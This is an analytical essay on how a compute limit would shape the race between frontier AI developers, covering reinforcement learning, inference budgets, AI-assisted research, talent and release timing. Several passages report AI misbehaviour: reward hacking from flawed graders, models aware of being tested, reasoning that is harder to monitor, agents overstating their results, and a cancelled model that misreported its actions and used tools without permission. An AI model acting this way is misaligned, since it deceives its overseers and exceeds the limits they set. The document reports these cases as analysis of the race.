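OpenAI gained 22 points with almost no change in loss, and Anthropic gained 10.5 with its three Sonnet models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. The pattern continues in 2026, though the differences are smaller. Opus 5.5 scored higher than the internal model from August despite having a worse loss. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum.

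GPT-4.5 is the most useful example for a race at a compute limit. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* says that OpenAI scaled up pretraining by another factor of ten for this model, then quietly retired it. GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, while o1, with a small amount of extra training, scored 15.5 points higher than GPT-4o. Even o3 probably used much less total compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI found that compute for reinforcement learning was growing tenfold every three to five months, and o3 came out about four months after o1. If o3 used ten times as much as o1, its reinforcement learning would have used no more compute than GPT-4o's pretraining, making its total at most about twice GPT-4o's.

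#### How far the comparison goes

Equal loss doesn't generally mean equal compute, because a developer with better methods can reach the same loss with a smaller run. GPT-4o and o1 may still have had the same pretraining compute, since their identical loss suggests that o1 started from GPT-4o's pretrained model. AI Futures' *Making sense of OpenAI's models* describes most of OpenAI's models as modifications of one another, in a family tree that the company keeps secret.

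The models in each group still came out months apart and had different amounts of post-training. Their scores also include gains from longer reasoning, which the published figures don't separate from gains from training. Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones, according to 机器之心, so the scores probably favour Claude slightly. The losses can't be compared between the two companies.

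A given improvement in loss does not produce a fixed gain in capability. 机器之心 reports that METR found OpenAI's loss has recently been improving faster, without a matching acceleration in the capabilities index.

#### Two years of flat pretraining at OpenAI

The table mostly compares each company with its own earlier models, but a race depends on differences between rivals. OpenAI's recent history offers some evidence about those differences. In Cotra and Denain's fit, OpenAI's loss fell by only 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Mowshowitz sees little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests a mundane reason for the flat curve, that OpenAI tried and failed to scale up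 pretraining for two years. During that period, OpenAI was in roughly the same position as a developer held at a pretraining limit.

In late 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the industry's capability trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, and that OpenAI alone accounted for the change. Anthropic's own trend steepened by roughly the same factor only in late 2025, after which it caught up. To nostalgebraist, it looks like large-scale reinforcement learning caused both changes and arrived at Anthropic about a year later.

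If that is right, a head start in post-training gave a developer about a year in the lead. The evidence is suggestive at best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points at constant loss in February 2025, so Anthropic was benefiting from post-training well before its trend changed. The loss of Anthropic's models then fell from 0.279 to 0.250 by April 2026, so better pretraining probably contributed to the later acceleration. Others attribute much of that acceleration to AI agents that help with research.

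### What more reinforcement learning buys

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two charts of the model's AIME scores, one against reinforcement learning compute and one against inference compute. The compute axes have no numbers, but each covers about a hundredfold increase on a logarithmic scale, and the scores lie close to a straight line. A hundred times as much inference compute raised the score from roughly 20% to 80%. The line for reinforcement learning is half as steep, so a hundredfold increase adds about 30 percentage points, and going from 20% to 80% by reinforcement learning alone would take a 10,000-fold increase. Each doubling of compute adds about 9 points for inference and 4.5 for reinforcement learning.

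The return is slower partly because reinforcement learning gives the model so little feedback. In pretraining every token has a right answer, whereas in reinforcement learning a single grade may have to cover an attempt of tens of thousands of tokens, without showing which of them mattered.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale also means that each further gain of the same size takes several times as much compute as the last. This hardly mattered early on, because reinforcement learning used so little compute. If it uses 5% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by less than half. The next tenfold increase brings it to five times as much as pretraining. At the growth rate Epoch AI found, a developer would go from 5% to five times in six to ten months. So the scaling gains that required the least compute are probably gone, although better environments and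 graders can still increase the gain from each operation. Frontier developers have not published how they divide compute between the two stages in their 2026 models.

### What longer runs buy

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measured how agents perform when they can use more tokens on each task. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, a budget of up to 5 million tokens improved results by about 22%. Some tasks could be completed only with a large budget. For example, no model could complete a simulated cyberattack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens.

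AISI also estimated time horizons, defined here as the time a skilled human needs for cybersecurity tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. AISI had earlier found that horizons at the smaller budget double every 4.7 months, so the twentyfold increase in tokens equals about 13 months of progress. If the horizon rises smoothly between the two budgets, tripling the budget adds as much as about five months of progress. By Ho and colleagues' estimate, a developer gains about the same amount by doubling its training efficiency, though the two figures come from very different measurements.

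These results come from tasks where an agent can check its work by running code or testing an attack. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from extra tokens than older ones, but they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### If the limit counts only pretraining

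Suppose the limit of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP applies to pretraining alone. One developer has 500,000 chips, its rival has 50,000, and each spends 35 days on reinforcement learning. At the chip speed assumed earlier, the larger fleet can perform 6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time, ten times the pretraining limit, while the smaller one can perform 6 × 10²⁵. On the slope in OpenAI's chart, that tenfold difference corresponds to about 15 percentage points on the maths exam.

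The larger fleet would probably gain less than this. A model writes each attempt one token at a time, so an attempt at a long task can take hours however many chips the company owns. Extra chips allow more attempts at once, but not many more rounds of learning in 35 days. The richer developer also needs good environments, or it will use ten times as much compute to teach its model the wrong things.

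A developer could still regain much of the advantage that the limit was supposed to remove, perhaps without giving up pretraining. As 机器之心 describes Kaplan's argument, developers would take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply very intensive reinforcement learning, and could include ordinary next-token prediction in that stage. A regulator would then have to decide where pretraining ends.

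A limit on pretraining is attractive mainly because outsiders can enforce it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that large pretraining runs need so much compute and energy that regulators can track them, and that scaling laws roughly predict what a run will produce. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect from outside because much of it consists of a model writing answers, as it also does when serving customers.

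#### Whether this would make models riskier

Kaplan worries that the common limits proposed by Pachocki would push developers towards riskier reinforcement learning. The same worry applies equally to a limit on pretraining compute. Intensive reinforcement learning can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of what its developer wanted. Anthropic runs thousands of environments, and a single badly designed grader can reward bad behaviour. 凤凰网 reports that the company has evidence flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

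Kaplan also argues that stronger pretrained models learn good behaviour more readily. Anthropic put four models through the same batch of post-training and scored their misbehaviour in automated audits, where lower is better. From smallest to largest, the models scored 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it might be under test, which may partly explain its better behaviour.

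The audits don't test the worry directly, because they compare different pretrained models after similar post-training rather than the same pretrained model after much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan acknowledges that more pretraining also carries a risk. OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan expects the monitoring models to improve too, and on balance thinks restricting only pretraining is more dangerous.

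If he is right, a pretraining limit would favour the developer most willing to push reinforcement learning hard. A more cautious company could lose the race even with a better pretrained model.

### If the limit counts all training

When the limit covers every stage, each operation spent on reinforcement learning is one fewer for pretraining. Moving a small share of the budget does little harm to pretraining. In the Chinchilla formula, with the constants given earlier, moving a sixth of the budget out of pretraining raises the part of the loss that training can still remove by about 3%, and moving half raises it by about 13%. R1-Zero's ratio corresponds to moving a sixth, so every competent developer would move at least that much.

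Beyond that point, dividing compute well takes skill. Epoch AI says researchers still have a poor understanding of how much each use of compute contributes, let alone how the uses interact. A developer that has measured this in its own experiments could beat a rival that has the same total compute and equally good data but guesses at the split.

The choice of tasks may matter even more, because attempts at long tasks use so much compute. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. For the 500-billion-parameter model in the worked example, writing a billion tokens takes about 10²¹ operations. The entire budget of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cover only 60,000 attempts of a billion tokens each, or 60 million of a million tokens each, leaving nothing for learning from them. A developer whose models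 could apply skills learned on short tasks to long ones would have a large advantage under such a limit. Smaller models also use less compute per attempt, so developers would probably choose smaller models than they would with no limit.

#### Counting the attempts

Even a limit on "all training" must define what counts as training. Suppose a model writes 16 equally long attempts and its developer uses only the best two to adjust the parameters. Writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six, so writing all 16 attempts takes 32 units of compute and learning from the best two takes 12. A rule that counted only the learning would omit nearly three-quarters of the total.

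Environments raise the same problem. Epoch AI notes that Moonshot AI used models to generate whole environments for Kimi K2, including the tools, tasks and grading rules, and that existing rules don't neatly cover the compute used to generate them.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest how to draw such lines for a limit on a company's total capabilities research. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their activities, and they would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up AI. They ignore activities that use little compute. For a per-model limit, the same approach would count every large computation whose output the model learns from, including failed attempts and grading. If a developer ran an old model for a very long time on hard problems and trained a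 new one to imitate its best answers, the old model's computation would count.

#### Inference remains free

Even a rule that broad doesn't cover the compute used to run a finished model. A task with a budget of 50 million tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations on the example model, so a developer could run 1.2 million such tasks before using as much compute as the training run did. Customers who pay by the token may not want to buy that much reasoning, but a company that uses its own model for research can choose to use that much if it has enough chips to spare.

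A developer with more chips can make up for a worse model by running it for longer, at least for a while. In AISI's tests, one recent model had a time horizon of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. The best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, which is shorter than the weaker model's with 50 million. When the best models also had 50 million tokens, their horizon rose to 14 hours.

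## Talent, experiments and AI-assisted research

Developers find better data filters, optimizers and training tasks by coding new ideas and testing them in training runs, usually ones much smaller than the final run. Most ideas fail, so a developer that can try more of them will tend to end up with better methods. The lead at a compute limit therefore depends partly on who has the strongest researchers and the most chips for experiments.

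### Researchers, chips and the pace of progress

The current debate about research speed often relies on a simple formula:

pace of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. In this model, the pace of progress depends on experiment compute and on labour, which includes the work of both people and AI. Progress means growth in training efficiency, so a developer with twice the pace makes the same improvement in half the time. Doubling labour alone raises the pace by 46%, and doubling experiment compute alone raises it by 37%. The model multiplies the two inputs because researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and the chips are useless without researchers to come up with experiments worth running.

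Suppose two developers start with equally good methods and researchers, and both train their final models at the limit of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. One has 200,000 chips for experiments and the other has 50,000. The first then progresses about 1.9 (4^0.45) times as fast. If the smaller developer makes its training three times as efficient in a year, the larger one makes its own nearly eight times as efficient. To match the larger developer's next model, the smaller one would need a training run 2.6 times the limit. The larger developer still has a compute advantage in experiments, even though the limit removes it from the final run. The smaller developer could keep up only with about 3.1 times as much research labour as the larger one.

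Actual compute gaps between the leading American developers are mostly smaller than fourfold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Anthropic 1 million or more, and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google DeepMind shares Google's chips with the cloud business and other products, so it may have had more or less than OpenAI. The gap between leading and smaller developers is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. The table applies the formula to these gaps, assuming equal labour and the same share of compute for experiments.

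| Comparison | Ratio of total compute | Ratio of research pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic, by data-centre power | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI and xAI, by chips | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Worked example | 4 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic and two Chinese developers combined, by spending | over 10 | over 2.8 |

The exponents are rough, and they may not hold under a limit. The benefits of some methods become clear only in large models. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. Researchers tested it mainly on small models in 2019, when memory was not much of a problem, and its value became clear only as models grew. A developer with few chips has to guess which small-scale results will carry over, while one with many can check. A limit makes checking easier because no final training run can exceed it. At 40% of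 peak speed, the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform about 350 runs of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a year, so a tenth of those chips would be enough for 35 full-size trials. Beyond that, more chips allow more trials but not more informative ones, so the benefit of extra experiment compute probably tapers off sooner under a low limit than the formula implies.

### How developers divide their chips

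The final training run uses a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion on research and training and $2 billion on serving users. Only a minority of the $5 billion went to the final runs of released models. At the chip price assumed earlier, a run of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP costs $84 million, less than 2% of the $5 billion.

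More recent compute splits are hard to find, and the one Dean and Larsen give is only an illustration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Serving customers has probably taken a growing share of compute. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026, and each chip used to serve customers leaves one fewer for experiments until the revenue pays for another.

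The same two companies show how loosely total compute predicts the winner. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. If the two had equal labour and divided their chips the same way, OpenAI should have progressed about 1.5 times as fast, but Anthropic caught up. Anthropic may have put a larger share of its chips into research, since OpenAI has to serve hundreds of millions of users, many of them for free. If it didn't, its researchers would have had to be about twice as productive as OpenAI's just to keep pace, unless it got much of what it needed from others.

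### How much AI already speeds up research

Until recently, the labour in AI research came from people. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on how far that has changed. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

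The public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

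Even a doubling surprised people who follow this closely. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Doubling progress takes much more than double the labour if nothing else changes. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result. Capabilities grow through both larger runs and better methods, so if only the methods have sped up, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Methods depend on both labour and experiment compute. If the two have equal weight, then with experiment compute fixed, labour has to rise by the square of that speed-up, or four to nine times (3.5 to 7.4 times with the exponents above). Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because the easiest ideas are found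 first, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about twelve times.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold speed-up as worth as much to the company as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including in meetings. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring more people, because ten people usually can't do in a day what one person does in ten days.

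#### Tadepalli's objection

Tadepalli thinks METR attributes too much of the acceleration to AI. If AI doubles the work each researcher gets done, twice as many ideas are ready to test, which makes every chip in the research cluster more valuable. If extra chips cost the same as before, the company's best choice is to double its experiment compute as well, and the pace of progress doubles. On a logarithmic scale, 55% of that gain comes from AI and 45% from the chips. Dividing the 80% that METR attributes to AI in the same proportions gives 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to experiment compute, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

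METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as an explanation, but training is only one use of chips. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, quotes an Anthropic researcher who feels "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code".

The weak point is the assumption about the cost of additional compute. Chips were scarce in 2026, with rental prices up about 30% by May, and a company that has already rented all the chips it can get has to take them from customers if it wants more. Barlark reports that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5 times with each doubling, which seems steep. But Anthropic's compute was already growing very fast before the acceleration, so continued growth at that rate can't explain the new pace. The dispute is also partly about definitions,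 since according to Tadepalli the company added the chips because AI had made them worth adding.

In a race at a compute limit, AI assistance makes experiment compute more important. If AI doubles a developer's research labour but the developer has no spare chips, its research speeds up by 46%. A rival with equally good AI and enough chips to double its experiments speeds up by 100%. Tadepalli concludes that his result supports rules that restrict research compute.

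#### A less exciting explanation

The acceleration may owe less to AI assistance than either METR or Tadepalli thinks. As described earlier, large-scale reinforcement learning may explain it instead. nostalgebraist, who makes that case, adds that nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024, because the agents weren't good enough then, and that the industry has not doubled its pace twice. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this explanation some support, finding that reasoning models improved about two to three times as fast as other models on three of the four measures it examined.

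*Over eight months of progress in two* quotes Anthropic's explanation for one of its largest jumps, a model from earlier in 2026 called Mythos. After interviewing the researchers involved, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research, without significant help from the AI available at the time. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025 than they do now. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence, including METR's strongest reasons for crediting AI with the current pace, so outsiders can't settle the question.

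### What the agents can and can't do

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents were running for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each human workday. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) warns that this is not a threefold speed-up, because the figure measures the agents' running time, not their output. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than these numbers, and says people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

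OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000. At that rate, agents use enough compute that a developer with few chips has to choose between running them and running experiments.

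Inventing a new method is harder than carrying out a task. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* gave two models thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. One task is a small sample, and the newest internal models are stronger. Still, the result is consistent with accounts from inside the companies, where people supply most of the important ideas and agents let them test far more of them, which makes good researchers more valuable for now.

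### Whether a small lead grows

If better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, the leading developer should extend its lead, and the formula gives an idea of how fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the uplift AI gives to research labour doubles every six months, and that one developer's internal models are three months ahead of its rival's. The leader then has 1.4 times as much effective labour and progresses about 21% faster. After a year, its lead has grown by two and a half months. The longer lead increases its labour advantage, so by the end of the second year the leader is more than ten months ahead.

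In this example the lead grows, though slowly at first. A fourfold gap in experiment compute would add about ten months to it in the first year alone.

Several things could slow the leader down. Its next ideas are harder to find, while its rivals are still working through easier ones. Rivals can also rent the leader's public models for their own research, which reduces the leader's advantage in AI assistance to the difference between its public and internal models. Companies try to prevent this, and Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes experts as deeply divided over whether harder ideas and limited compute will stop AI progress from accelerating itself. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration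 over the next year.

The record so far does not show a runaway leader. OpenAI was ahead when reasoning models arrived, and Anthropic overtook it. But AI agents have been good enough to matter for only about a year. No other developer has had an assessment like METR's, so outsiders cannot compare how much each company gains from its own AI.

### What companies pay for researchers

Developers that can't buy a larger training run can still spend more on pay. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license technology from the chatbot company Character.AI, largely to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer. In the summer of 2025, Meta began recruiting from all its main rivals. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and the *New York Times* reported that one 24-year-old researcher accepted a package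 worth about $250 million over four years. According to Epoch AI, Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to top researchers and promised them "industry-leading levels of compute".

In the formula, a researcher with four times as many chips gets 1.9 times as much done. A developer with more chips can therefore afford to pay more for the same person, and ambitious people have a reason to join it even at the same salary. So the experiment compute that a limit leaves unrestricted may also help to attract talent.

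Hiring a researcher from a rival widens the gap between the two companies roughly twice as much as hiring one from outside the industry, because the rival also loses a researcher. If 50 researchers move between two companies that had 500 each, and all are equally good, the formula gives the new employer a 12% faster pace than its rival. Hiring 50 people from outside the industry would have made it only 5% faster. The real effect depends on who moves, since a few people in each company probably account for a large part of its important ideas.

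Even so, Meta's spending did not quickly put it among the leading developers. In May 2026, nearly a year after the hiring spree, Epoch AI still described the company as trying to catch up. By then xAI, which had built some of the world's largest data centres, had agreed to rent all of one and part of another to Anthropic. Chips evidently weren't enough for xAI either, or it would have used them itself instead of renting them to a rival.

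#### Moves and departures

Researchers change employers often. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80% of its staff after two years, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to leave Anthropic for OpenAI, although Anthropic had far fewer people to lose.

The effect of departures on a company is harder to judge. In 2020 and 2021 Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 without them, so its work hardly seemed to suffer. The departures hurt OpenAI more five years later, when Anthropic overtook it.

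A second group left OpenAI in 2024, including chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, chief technology officer Mira Murati, and co-founder John Schulman, who joined Anthropic. Murati announced her departure in the same month that OpenAI released o1, which put the company ahead of every other developer. OpenAI's pretraining stalled in these years, but the departures are a poor explanation because progress had slowed well before most of these people left.

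Meta is a clearer case of damage. By the spring of 2025, 11 of the 14 researchers credited on the paper about its first Llama model had left, and the Llama 4 models it released that April were disappointing. Two of the 14 had co-founded the French company Mistral in April 2023. Five months later, Mistral released a 7-billion-parameter model that beat Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every benchmark Mistral reported. Even here, the departures may be both a cause and an effect of Meta's problems, since people also leave projects that are going badly.

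### How fast know-how spreads

Mistral's quick start shows how departing researchers can limit a developer's lead in methods. They can't hand over their old employer's code, but they remember which ideas worked and, perhaps more usefully, which didn't. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so most of them can join a rival the next day. In Britain, Google DeepMind has paid some departing staff not to work for competitors for up to a year, according to *Business Insider*. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, much of what they know will be out of date by the time they join a competitor.

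Publication spreads methods more widely, though frontier companies now publish little about their best ones. Knowing that a method works is sometimes enough for rivals to develop their own version. OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 but kept its training secret and hid the model's written reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Google had an experimental reasoning model three months later. DeepSeek released R1 a month after that and explained in detail how it had trained the model. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet the following month.

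Followers can also save work by training on a leader's outputs. In DeepSeek's own tests, the same 32-billion-parameter model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME maths exam after large-scale reinforcement learning and 73% after training to imitate R1's answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If a compute limit counted only the imitating model's training, a follower could benefit from a rival's compute as well as its methods.

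Epoch AI found that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones across all kinds of capability by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Part of that lag comes from Chinese developers having less compute for final training runs, a disadvantage that a compute limit would remove. The lag due to methods alone is presumably shorter.

Faster research can't extend a developer's lead beyond the time its rivals need to copy its methods. In the worked example, a fourfold advantage in experiments puts the larger developer ten months ahead after a year. If the smaller one could reproduce every new method within seven months, the lead from ordinary research would stop growing at seven months, however many chips the larger developer had.

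The same seven-month lead would be a bigger advantage as research accelerates, however. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a seven-month lead is equivalent to having about 2.8 times as much compute. If AI doubled the pace of progress for everyone and copying still took seven months, the lead would be equivalent to about 8 times as much. AI might speed up copying too, since reproducing a known result is the kind of well-defined task that agents do best. But if a developer keeps its strongest model for its own research, rivals can't train on that model's answers, and the developer's methods spread mainly through people who leave.

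## Release timing and distribution

Two developers could train equally good models at the compute limit and still have very different numbers of customers. One might release a month earlier, have a deal that puts its assistant on most new phones, or own enough chips to serve everyone who wants to use its model. A compute limit restricts none of these advantages, but it could change the time between rivals' releases.

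### When the limit goes up

Developers now start their largest runs at different times, whenever their chips, data and designs are ready. If regulators raised a compute limit on a date announced in advance, every developer would spend the months before it preparing the largest run the new limit allowed, and most would start within days of each other. The order of release would then depend on how fast each could train, fix and test its model.

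If the limit doubles to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a developer with 500,000 chips finishes the run in 7 days at the chip speed assumed earlier, and one with 50,000 finishes in 69. If the remaining work and safety testing take each developer 65 days, the larger developer releases two months earlier. It would lose that lead if its model failed the safety tests and needed nine more weeks of work.

The leading American developers are much closer together. If OpenAI and Anthropic each used a tenth of the chips they had at the end of 2025, OpenAI's run would take about 20 days and Anthropic's about 35. Good engineering could make up some of the difference, because large runs often break down. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, during a 54-day stretch of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips. Its engineers had automated most of the recovery and kept the run going more than 90%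 of the time.

Developers would not all start training at the same time under a limit that depends on evidence instead of a date. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the limits would rise one threshold at a time, and that developers would have to show at each one that their safeguards were adequate. If each developer could go ahead as soon as it passed, one that passed a month before its rivals could also start training a month before them, so being good at safety work would help it win the race.

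### Racing to be first, or waiting

Releasing early brings in customers before a rival can, but waiting leaves time to improve the model. Suppose the first of two developers to release earns, in billions of dollars,

2 + 0.5 × weeks spent improving the model

up to a maximum of 8 after 12 weeks, and the second earns 5 whenever it releases. A developer with no rival would wait the full 12 weeks. With a rival, each would rather release in week 11 than come second in week 12, and rather release in week 10 than come second in week 11. This continues back to week 6, when coming first is worth 5, the same as coming second. One of them releases then, and neither earns more than 5. Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed this kind of race in 1985.

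Now suppose one developer works faster, so that releasing first is worth 1 more to it at every date. It is willing to release first from week 4, but it can wait until just before week 6, when its rival would become willing to do the same. The faster developer earns 6 and the rival earns 5. Again, a small advantage that both developers know about is enough to decide who releases first.

The incentive reverses if the second developer can learn enough from the first. If coming second were worth 9, each would wait for the other to go first. A follower can see which features customers pay for, how attackers get around the safeguards and what regulators object to. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and OpenAI and Google followed with similar programming tools in April and June.

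When the compute limit rises in steps, a developer loses more by delaying a release. If the limit rises every six months and each rise brings a new set of models, a developer that releases a month late loses about a sixth of the time in which its model is competitive.

### What recent safety delays cost

*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two related models, Sol and Luna, later that month. The company planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but cancelled the release on 28 September. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the new model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to go ahead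 with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it went about a month longer than planned without a new top model. Safety work also interrupted its training and used compute in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and said that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company also estimated that monitoring its models took about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitored. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models in late September.

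Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage from Amodei's November essay in which Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

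If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, six weeks of progress is equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute. Anthropic probably gave up less than that, because its researchers could keep improving the design while they waited. But a commenter on StanislavKrym's post points out that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Investors seemed unworried. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. However, one morning's share price is weak evidence about a race that lasts years.

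Both companies slowed down within a few months of each other, so their delays may have partly cancelled out. A company that delays alone could be overtaken. This risk is greatest for whoever is ahead, because the most capable models need the most safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that Astra was the first of its models to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and therefore needed stronger protections before release. Developers with equally capable models would face different delays if their standards differed, so under a shared compute limit with voluntary safety standards, the less careful one could well release first.

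### Finishing a model without releasing it

Models can reach the public in a different order from the one in which developers finish them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, but held it back for more safety testing and to avoid setting off a race. Amodei writes that Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead "at many points", and holding Claude back was probably one of the most expensive of those decisions.

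A developer can use a finished model in its own research immediately, so a developer that releases late loses customers but doesn't necessarily slow down. However, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use as a separate stage with its own alignment tests and monitoring, and a model that hides what it has done may be too risky to use internally as well as to release.

Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the promise hopelessly inadequate. Over six generations of models, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

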